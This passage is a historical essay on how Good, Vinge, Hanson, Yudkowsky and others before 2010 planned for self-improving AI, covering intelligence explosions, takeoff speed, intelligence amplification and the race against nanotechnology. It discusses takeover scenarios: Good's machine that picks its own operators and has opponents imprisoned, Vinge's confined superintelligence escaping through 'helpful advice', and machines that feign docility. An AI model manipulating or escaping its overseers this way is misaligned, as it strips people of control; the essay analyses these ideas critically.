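# How futurists and AI researchers before 2010 planned for self-improving AI

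## The idea of a self-improving machine and I. J. Good's first proposals

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) improves its own design and uses the gain to find further improvements. Engineers have always used tools to make better tools, but a human does the designing each time. In recursive self-improvement the machine does the designing, so each improved version is also a better designer. The British statistician Irving John Good argued that this process would produce machines that far surpass human intelligence, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Between 1959 and 2009, Good and a small number of novelists, futurists and AI researchers planned for that event, though nobody could build such a machine at the time.

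Suppose an AI can do the work of the programmers who wrote it, and needs twelve months to find changes that double its speed. Running twice as fast, it needs six months for a second doubling of the same difficulty, then three months for a third. The whole series takes less than two years, however many doublings it contains. But if each doubling is twice as hard to find as the one before, each takes twelve months, and the AI's speed doubles only once a year. A central issue in a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was which of these cases is closer to the truth.

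Later writers added terms for how the process starts and how fast it goes. A seed AI begins below human level, but its builders design it to improve itself until it passes that level, so they don't have to write a human-level mind by hand. Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that revised some of its own rules of thumb, was an early and very limited step in this direction. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes hours or weeks, and a soft takeoff takes years or more. Planners care about the difference because a hard takeoff leaves no time to react or add safeguards once it begins, while a soft takeoff lets governments and rival laboratories watch what happens and change course.

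Much of the later planning came from a few overlapping circles. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, started a mailing list in 1991 that hosted hundreds of discussions of these ideas, according to Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (written as lukeprog, 2012). Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, the construction of machinery atom by atom. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in July 2000 as a nonprofit to build a Friendly seed AI, meaning one whose goals benefit humans and stay that way as it rewrites itself. The academic AI community, made up of university and company researchers whose main American society is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), came to the subject late. Good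 had stated the problem and a first set of answers before any of the first three groups existed.

### A codebreaker's speculation

Good was a Cambridge mathematician who arrived at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in May 1941 and worked in a section headed by Alan Turing. He later worked on Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers. The IEEE Computer Society lists him among seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus. In a 1996 interview with the statistician David Banks, Good recalled talking with Turing at Bletchley about machine intelligence and automatic chess.

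Others had come close to the idea of an intelligence explosion before Good. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves. In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Lukeprog quotes both as forerunners. Good added a specific mechanism, machines designing machines, and some advice about what to do.

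IBM asked Good, as a consultant, to evaluate the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons that learned to tell shapes apart. Good lectured on it at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the text as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the text concerns neurons, but it also defines learning. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure, in the light of experience, in ways that tend to improve that procedure. The method it uses to make those changes is also a procedure, which Good called type II, and it too can improve with experience, "and so on". Good used this hierarchy of procedures to guess at the function of the layers of the brain's cortex, but it also describes recursive self-improvement reasonably well.

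The explosion appears only on the last page of the text. Once somebody had a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could have it design a better one. From then on, machines would handle all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Three years later, Good made a fuller argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short chapter in a collection of scientific guesses that he helped to edit. He noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the hard part comes early, in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. He thought the lizard was limited mainly by its small brain, so anyone who could build a machine equal to it could probably build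 one equal to a baby, at many times the expense. Going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add a small percentage to the cost.

The builders would then train their Newton much as people raise a child, beginning with demonstration, reward and punishment and going on to conversation. Once it had learned enough, they would explain to it how they had built it and set it to work on a successor that was bigger and, for its size, much cheaper to run or build. From then on, Good wrote, science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before. Medicine would advance greatly from one month to the next, and human scientists might play only a minor part.

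The step from baby to baby Newton is the most convincing part of Good's argument. Newton's brain cannot have differed much from his neighbours' in size or materials, so whatever set him apart was a small physical difference. But a small change can still be hard to find, and Good did not say how an engineer would know which one to make. The first step is weaker because it treats the time evolution took as a measure of engineering difficulty. The same chapter opens with programs that already played draughts and proved elementary theorems, which no lizard can do, so programmers in 1962 were plainly producing abilities in a different order from evolution.

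In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden objected on television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good answered him in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He granted that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build a machine far beyond any human for double the cost. The factor of two is a guess that the paper does not derive. The 1962 chapter contains a better reply to Bowden. Good observed there that machines could exchange thoughts directly, while human committees depend on speech, which is slow. A large number of machines with Newton's intellect might therefore work as a single mind, which people cannot do.

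The 1965 paper also defined an ultraintelligent machine, in terms nearly everyone has used since, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The argument is logically neat but relies heavily on the definition, since a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at machine design. It leaves open how hard the first such machine is to build, and whether each successor comes more quickly or more slowly than the last.

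Good thought it "odds on" that machines would face no ceiling, but he allowed in 1962 that they might hit one and turn out merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry at great speed. In a note he considered one reason for such a limit. A brain, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise above a certain number of neurons, much as companies and countries can grow too large, and this might explain why genius sits close to madness. He preferred duller explanations, that geniuses are perhaps often badly treated when young and that human heads may be about as large as they can be before their owners become top-heavy. If there was a ceiling, his main hope for an explosion in the sciences and arts was to breed exceptionally gifted men and women, who might then find a way to raise it.

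Good's predicted dates changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that one would be built within a century at all, which he thought likely. In 1962 he offered 1978, "for what it is worth". In the 1965 paper he was less precise, calling an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, but none was built by then. His predictions about method were more accurate. He expected in the 1965 paper that the first such machine would rest on a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by reward and punishment, and be fluent in ordinary language, which broadly describes the AI systems of the 2020s.

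### What Good proposed to do about it

The planning in these texts takes up perhaps two pages in total, scattered among jokes and discussions of neurons and probabilities. Good never assembled it into a programme, but several later plans start from something he said in passing.

His first proposal concerned the machine's goals. In 1959 he wrote that whether the explosion led to a Utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He did not go on to explain how to give a machine an aim, or what serving people would mean when people disagree. But like most of the later planners, he wanted the safeguard to be part of the machine's motives.

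On the same page, Good worried that the transition to intelligent machines would be too fast. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones, which is close to what later writers called a hard takeoff. He proposed putting effort into simulating intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers, which would produce partial successes, lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This early plan for softening a takeoff had a drawback that Good did not discuss. Research that produces useful halfway machines also brings the critical machine closer, so the plan might not gain time overall.

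In the 1962 chapter, Good also thought that there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He did not expect the Cold War to prevent this. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and called the merger a possible route to world government.

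Even allowing for the joke, the reasoning has a gap. The two machines would choose to merge only if their aims were compatible, and each government would have had strong reason to build its machine to serve that government. If the machines merged anyway, they would have settled the most important political question on Earth themselves, and it is hard to see what would be left for the United Nations to control. Four years later, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* used a similar premise. As lukeprog notes, its arms race between American and Soviet computers ends with a machine in charge of the planet.

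By 1965 Good saw the project as urgent, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He offered surprisingly little support for this. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve social problems, including those it caused, but he named no particular danger that required it. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk, points to the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and connects Good's confidence to his experience at Bletchley, where computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal enemy. This reading is plausible, and Good himself later described his opening sentence as a product of the Cold War.

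In the paper, Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with John Maynard Keynes, whom an economist had valued at £100 billion or more to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or about £100 million. On those figures, the investment would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

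That calculation holds only if the finished machine benefits people. Let *p* be the chance that it does, and suppose a bad outcome destroys as much value as a good one creates. The expected value of finishing the machine is then *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 megakeynes, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A small chance of building the machine can therefore justify the expense only if the machine is more likely to help people than to harm them. By the same formula, safeguards that raise *p* by one percentage point are worth a fiftieth of a megakeynes, which is twenty million times the sum Good thought anyone would advance. By his own accounting, research on control should have been the best investment available, but Good gave it half a sentence in the 1965 paper.

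### Asking the machine how to control it

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that writers who quote this passage often leave out the condition.

Taken literally, the plan is circular. People who do not know how to control the machine ask it for instructions. Those instructions are safe to follow only if the machine answers honestly and aims to serve human interests, but such a machine is already under control in the sense that matters.

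A more generous reading is that docility might come in degrees and might not last. A newly educated first machine could be obedient but unable to guarantee that the machines it was about to design would be too. It would advise people on how to control those successors, and each generation would do the same for the next. The idea is workable, but humans would first have to make one machine trustworthy without a machine's help, and be able to tell that they had succeeded.

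Good planned to train that first link through the upbringing he described in 1962, with rewards and punishments. Such training strengthens the behaviour the teacher sees, but it does not show why the pupil behaves well. A machine that had learned to please its instructors would look the same as one that wished them well. Good had noticed part of this problem. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he proposed that people would say a machine had made a "judgement" when it reached a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand, and he expected reinforcement to produce such decisions. He counted this as a sign of intelligence, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to check whether the machine's advice on control is honest.

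Advice may be easier to check than to invent, as a proof often is. Engineers might test a proposed control on small machines first, or have several machines criticise one another's suggestions. Good proposed no such checks, and his definition makes them difficult, because a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity is also better at making a bad argument look sound. His 1959 forecast of a very short transition would also leave little time for trials.

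Good's treatment of selfishness has the same blind spot. He knew a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. In 1962 he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger, and in 1965 he added that it could gradually change "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. A machine that cares about its own survival has no motive to refuse such an upgrade, so selfishness would not stop the intelligence explosion. But this solution offers unlimited growth to a machine that puts its own interests above its builders' wishes. Good treated the machine's selfishness as an obstacle to progress, when on his own account of the stakes it was a reason to stop.

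Few of his contemporaries went further. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, also expected machines to pass human intelligence and saw no reason for them to stop there. *The Mind of the Machine* reproduces a passage in which he left open whether people could keep some sort of control, "assuming that we would want to".

### Second thoughts

Good returned to planning when he was a professor at Virginia Tech. *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970) repeats the forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposes an association to deal with the dangers. It also mentions a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, similar to the United Nations machine of 1962. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, Good explained that even a small chance of the machine's early arrival justified starting at once, because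 the consequences would be so large. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute, which took up roughly the work he had in mind, opened in 2000.

The 1970 article also contains Good's most careful thinking about control. When some people suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, propose that they be paid well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines as closely as they watch that of politicians.

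Early in this story, the machine acts only by making sensible-sounding recommendations, which people follow. Five years earlier, Good had written that people would keep control by using the machine's advice, and here he described how that advice could lead them to lose control. The quoted passages don't connect the two ideas, and Good did not abandon the earlier one. In 1982 he wrote that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions an ethical machine would need answered, and that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. Like asking the machine how to control it, this approach is circular, because people would need the answers to make the machine ethical in the first place.

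Good later changed his mind about survival. In 1998, when he was in his eighties, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. In the biography, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and that he thought people were lemmings.

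The evidence is one short note, known through Barrat's quotation, and Good, who spent his career on probabilities, used the cautious word "suspects". He reasoned that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had expected the rivalry between America and Russia to end when their two machines met and joined.

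## Vernor Vinge's case for amplifying human intelligence

International competition, which made Good a pessimist in 1998, was already a main premise of Vernor Vinge's plan five years earlier. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He started from Good's intelligence explosion but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

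Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity. He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a simple model fails. He later had to explain to several critics that he meant people's models of the future would stop working, not that anything would become infinite.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes made him more confident that one of them would work.

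Vinge expected this to happen within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The forecast rests mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the human brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so thinking machines would arrive only once hardware was well past the brain's level. For pure AI, his latest date of 2030 therefore works only if hardware matched the brain in the earlier part of Moravec's range. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally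 believed, which would have left the computers of 1992 short of the brain's power by a factor of up to ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, there might never be a Singularity.

Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that a "Post-Human era" would begin "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, he argued, but humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, he thought machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

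### The argument by elimination

Vinge then asked whether people could avoid the Singularity or make it safe, and he rejected three ways of doing so.

Vinge thought a ban on AI research wouldn't stop progress, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got it first.

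Vinge's argument that countries would break a ban is in tension with his view that nobody could control a superhuman machine. If nobody could control one, a country would gain nothing by finishing it, and a government that understood this would stop. The argument still holds because Vinge applied it to every advance in automation. Each step before the dangerous one brings an advantage, and he thought even the researchers might not know which step was the dangerous one. But he took for granted that governments could not detect and punish violations well enough to deter them.

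Another way was confinement. Eric Drexler had argued in 1986 that people could physically restrain superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge answered by imagining someone locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He thought that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the jailers.

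Confinement fails because of the machine's advice, much as in Good's 1970 story of a machine that recommends its own operators. A confined machine is useful only if people act on what it tells them, and they are worse than the machine at predicting where its suggestions will lead. Speed alone proves less than Vinge suggested, though. If the operators take a day to answer a question, the machine waits some 2,700 subjective years for the reply, so it has plenty of time to think about them but learns about them slowly. They can also refuse any advice they do not understand. But they would then lose much of the machine's value, and less cautious rivals would pull ahead, so confinement too depends on how hard people are competing.

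Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weak superhumanity". He expected "strong superhumanity" to differ in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time. A strongly superhuman mind would presumably be even harder to confine than a merely faster one, because it would be so much more capable than the people confining it.

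The last option was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, so human competition would favour the dangerous ones. He was sorry to give up the idea of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

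This argument depends on how much safety rules would reduce a machine's ability, and Vinge offered no estimate. On his figures, a machine that lost nine tenths of its ability to the rules would still be a hundred times as capable as its owner, who would have little reason to complain unless a rival had the unrestricted version. If the rules reduced its ability by only a few per cent, many buyers would probably accept the loss to get a machine that reliably did what they wanted.

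After dismissing bans, confinement and rules, Vinge turned to the starting conditions. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that since people would start this one, they could try to start it in a less harmful way. He admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. The outcomes he hoped to avoid included human extinction and one he thought might be more frightening, in which minds of roughly human ability serve as components of larger machines, with some of those minds doing nothing but signal processing.

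### Amplifying people instead

Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate AI. It covers three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Engineers could build on a working mind without first having to find out what a mind is. Much of the work was already under way, though its developers often did not think of it as intelligence amplification. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

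Amplification also fits Vinge's view of competition better than a ban does. People benefit from adopting a better tool, so nobody has to persuade or force them. Vinge did not want to cut funding for AI research, because he expected discoveries in AI and amplification to help each other.

Vinge listed concrete projects, most of which an ordinary computer science department could have started in 1993. One was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, and Vinge hoped that such teams would do for amplification what letting computers into tournaments had done for AI. Another was to have people and computers solve problems together. Engineers often leave a computer to look for the best design by making one small improvement after another, a method called hill climbing. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's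 intuition guide the search. He also thought the software that advised managers on decisions was too much like an oracle, and he wanted guidance from the user to matter as much as information from the program.

For groups, Vinge proposed software that treated a team on a local network as a single "combination organism", with its own rules of order to keep discussion on its subject and separate members' expertise from their egos. He expected the internet to advance fastest and thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He pointed to the system administrators of the day, who he thought could not have kept their machines running without the collective help they got on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

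Direct links between brains and computers were a more distant prospect. Vinge wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connections as they formed.

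Vinge reviewed the paper in 2003, and his notes appear in the 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*. While preparing them, he reread Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had already proposed human-computer chess teams and suggested that a partnership of people and machines might be a step toward the ultraintelligent machine. By 2003, the former world champion Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, called "advanced chess", but as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still did not admit such teams.

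For a while the teams did very well. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament for human-computer teams, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. But chess programs kept improving, and within a decade or so the human partner added little or nothing. Teams now compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and most games at the top level end in draws.

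This is a problem for Vinge's plan. He expected competition to make bans and safety rules fail, but once a machine does better alone, competitors also gain by dropping the human. Chess may exaggerate the problem, because its rules never change and everyone agrees on who has won. A human partner probably stays useful for longer in work where people first have to decide what a good result would be.

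### Vinge's doubts about safety

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but by the end of the 1993 paper he was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. His worries were about people. One of his informal reviewers had told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that millions of years of evolution make humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Even the group software had a political drawback, because in the wrong setting it would strengthen whoever made the rules.

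These doubts weaken the case for amplification considerably. An amplified person starts with human values, which is an advantage over an AI whose goals nobody understands, but those values include ambition and a willingness to fight. Speaking in September 2005, Vinge offered two partial remedies. He said that governments and others should encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible should share in the benefits. He also argued more modestly that amplification could help researchers keep up with events and give them some control, even if it did not slow the transition.

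Amplifying human intelligence would help most in a soft takeoff, which Vinge's 2003 notes describe as taking decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a hard takeoff, lasting only a few hundred hours, would be very difficult to plan for. The worst case he could imagine was an arms race between two countries, each running a secret project, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours.

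### The 1998 discussion

By the late 1990s thousands of people had talked about the Singularity, but in Robin Hanson's opinion they rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Good, Minsky, Drexler and Moravec were invited but did not comment. An open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

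Several commentators attacked the claim that nobody could know what lies beyond the Singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued that if this were true, people could not plan for the Singularity, because they could not tell which present actions or starting conditions would lead to a better world. He thought some things were predictable. The builders of a superintelligence would influence its values, and if they made no serious mistake, those values would largely determine what the world became.

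Vinge compared humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson objected that goldfish cannot understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general.

Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he could defend the milder claim that progress after the Singularity would be qualitatively harder to understand than progress before it. He had even come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. The concession was useful because choosing starting conditions makes sense only if people can foresee some of the results.

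Vinge fared less well in the dispute over timing. In his comment, Hanson criticized the assumption that each improvement is as easy to find as the last. He thought people usually make the easy ones first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of extra schooling eventually falls. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the design problems had also become harder.

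Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted both that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence and that superintelligence would quickly change the world. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet managed to raise it. A very fast mind of human quality would still have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies and other people to change anything physical. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose.

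More's point about experiments is the hardest for Vinge to answer, because Vinge's analogy concerns only the speed of simulation. A machine can simulate what it can model well enough, but for anything else it has to wait for the results of experiments in the real world. Vinge spent most of his reply to More on a different scenario, in which human-level AI never arrives. He referred More to an earlier answer about the speed of the transition, and added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

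That earlier answer, a reply to Bostrom, repeated the 1993 analogy of faster and faster simulations. In the post *Singularity* (1998), Hanson took it to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and raised two problems. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although the human brain had not become faster, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. From economic modelling that year, Hanson estimated that a shift to much faster growth was about a century and a half away.

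The history of the brain is weak evidence against Vinge, because it shows only that progress can speed up for reasons other than faster processors, which might still speed it up further. The history of computers is a better objection. The programmer Hal Finney answered it in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), suggesting that computers were still too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson replied that even an economy dominated by computers might double only every two years or so, which would be far faster than any growth in history but much too slow for a transformation in a month.

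Bostrom made the most specific argument for a fast transition in a post of 8 September 1998. He assumed that mature nanotechnology would allow people to copy human brains into computers, and he relied on Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the brain's processing power. A mind running on it would experience more than two thousand years in a day. The copied minds would design better computers, and since they could run a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, they would not have to wait for humans to do the physical work. Bostrom concluded that all this could happen in less than 24 hours.

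The argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI software, and it answers part of More's objection about experiments. But it assumes that nanotechnology and brain copying arrive in nearly perfect form before slower and cruder versions have changed the world. Vinge liked that it avoided most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible, though he noted that its most conservative form would produce only weak superhumanity.

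In a later post, Hanson (1998) wrote that a convincing case would begin with the past returns on investment in computers, and then identify what would change to make growth so much faster. Vinge did not attempt this. In a message of 16 September, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress and that it would make later progress harder to understand. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from networks of many small processors, which was also the kind of takeoff he considered hardest to plan for. He ranked no Singularity at all second. Intelligence amplification, the route he had recommended, tied for third with a gradual merging of humanity and its machines.

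Hanson gave up, answering "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had been open about dealing in scenarios, but it is accurate about the speed claim, which still rested on the 1993 analogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also in the debate, thought Vinge was right but agreed that the idea was hard to test. In a reply on the list, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that people could debate it properly only with a specific model, such as the design of a particular seed AI.

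### The forecast in December 2026

In 2003 Vinge still considered his dates reasonable, but he had become more interested in how they might prove wrong. He thought the best argument against the Singularity was that people might never learn to write software good enough to use the hardware. He half-jokingly called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that rule, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

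In his 1998 reply to More, Vinge had also said to watch how programmers built large systems. If they kept engineering them step by deterministic step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, artificial neural networks overtook other methods of image recognition, and even their builders cannot fully predict what the largest ones will do.

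Vinge died in 2024. As he expected, nobody built a superhuman intelligence before 2005, and his forecast period has four years left. Of his four routes, computers have advanced much further than brain interfaces or biology. AI systems now outperform human experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but none does so at all of them, and there has been no sudden transformation within a month or a day.

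## The Plan to Singularity: building a self-improving AI before nanotechnology

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky argued that people needed a specific model of the Singularity to discuss it properly. Little more than a year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described step by step how to cause one. Yudkowsky, then 20, announced the document on the Extropians' mailing list on 1 January 2000. It was as long as a book, at about 400 kilobytes, and its topics ranged from a new programming language to salaries at an institute that did not yet exist.

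Yudkowsky's goal was stricter than the Singularity in Vinge's sense. He wanted at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. Failure meant any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He worried less about "grey goo", self-copying machines that get loose and consume everything, than about deliberate war. He thought powerful organisations would develop the weapons at full speed, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. In his view, the world had avoided nuclear war during forty years of Cold War because nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make their use unlikely, and nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits.

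He admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into war and could find no account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage of its development. This gap is serious because the whole timetable depends on those capabilities.

Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI could prevent a war fought with nanotechnology by developing the technology itself and using it to disarm everyone, so the AI had to come first. He set a deadline of 2010 and preferred 2005, since he did not think people could count on having until 2020. He also ruled out holding nanotechnology back, because he believed that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage.

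Yudkowsky called his method of choosing between futures "navigation". To value an action, a planner lists the possible futures, multiplies the value of each by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. In his example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while another gives a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. He did not calculate which action was better, but his argument for haste requires this kind of comparison.

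If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth 0, and a world where neither has happened yet is worth *v*, then the riskier action is worth 0.5 + 0.2*v* and the safer one 0.45 + 0.35*v*. The safer action is better whenever *v* is above one third. Yudkowsky thought that life as people know it must end either in self-destruction or in better minds, so *v* is the chance that a world which waits will reach the Singularity later. On these numbers, people should hurry only if they think that chance is below one third.

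By Yudkowsky's own rule, a planner should not use navigation when small changes in the assumptions change the advice. He based his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive on a forecast of 2015 that Drexler gave *Wired* in 1995. He moved the midpoint of his own forecast to 2012, and then to 2010 or earlier after news of technical breakthroughs and large investments. A delay of twenty or thirty years would have removed most of the reason to race to build AI first, and he had little evidence against such a delay.

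### Why AI and not better humans

Vinge had recommended amplifying human intelligence, but Yudkowsky chose AI and explained why in his appendix on navigation. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. People whose brains had been modified in childhood would start to contribute in 2030. Adults re-engineered to think more rationally might appear in 2015, and headbands linking a brain to a computer in 2020. Nanotechnology was due in 2010, so all of these would come too late.

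The question was therefore how far money and effort could bring each date forward. Yudkowsky judged that AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, while uploading was thirty years behind and harder to speed up. He also thought people could not wait to improve their brains with nanotechnology, because nanotechnological weapons would probably come first. Weapons that work in the open air are much less advanced than machines that work safely inside a body.

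His case against uploading is strong if one accepts the dates, but his case against other kinds of enhancement is less clear-cut. By his own estimates, re-engineered adults would arrive five years before AI and headbands at the same time as AI, so AI's only advantage over them was that it could progress faster. That is plausible, since a programmer can test an idea in an afternoon, much faster than a brain surgeon can.

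Yudkowsky expected some readers to prefer uploading anyway, because a mind that began as a human might turn out kinder. He doubted that starting as a human would make a difference. Even if it did, he argued, supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI projects, because infighting would make both routes less likely to succeed before the war.

### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky worked out the technical steps in reverse. He published a design for a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998. On 28 April 1999, he saw a way to reach that design, starting from a new programming language he had been assembling from programming tricks.

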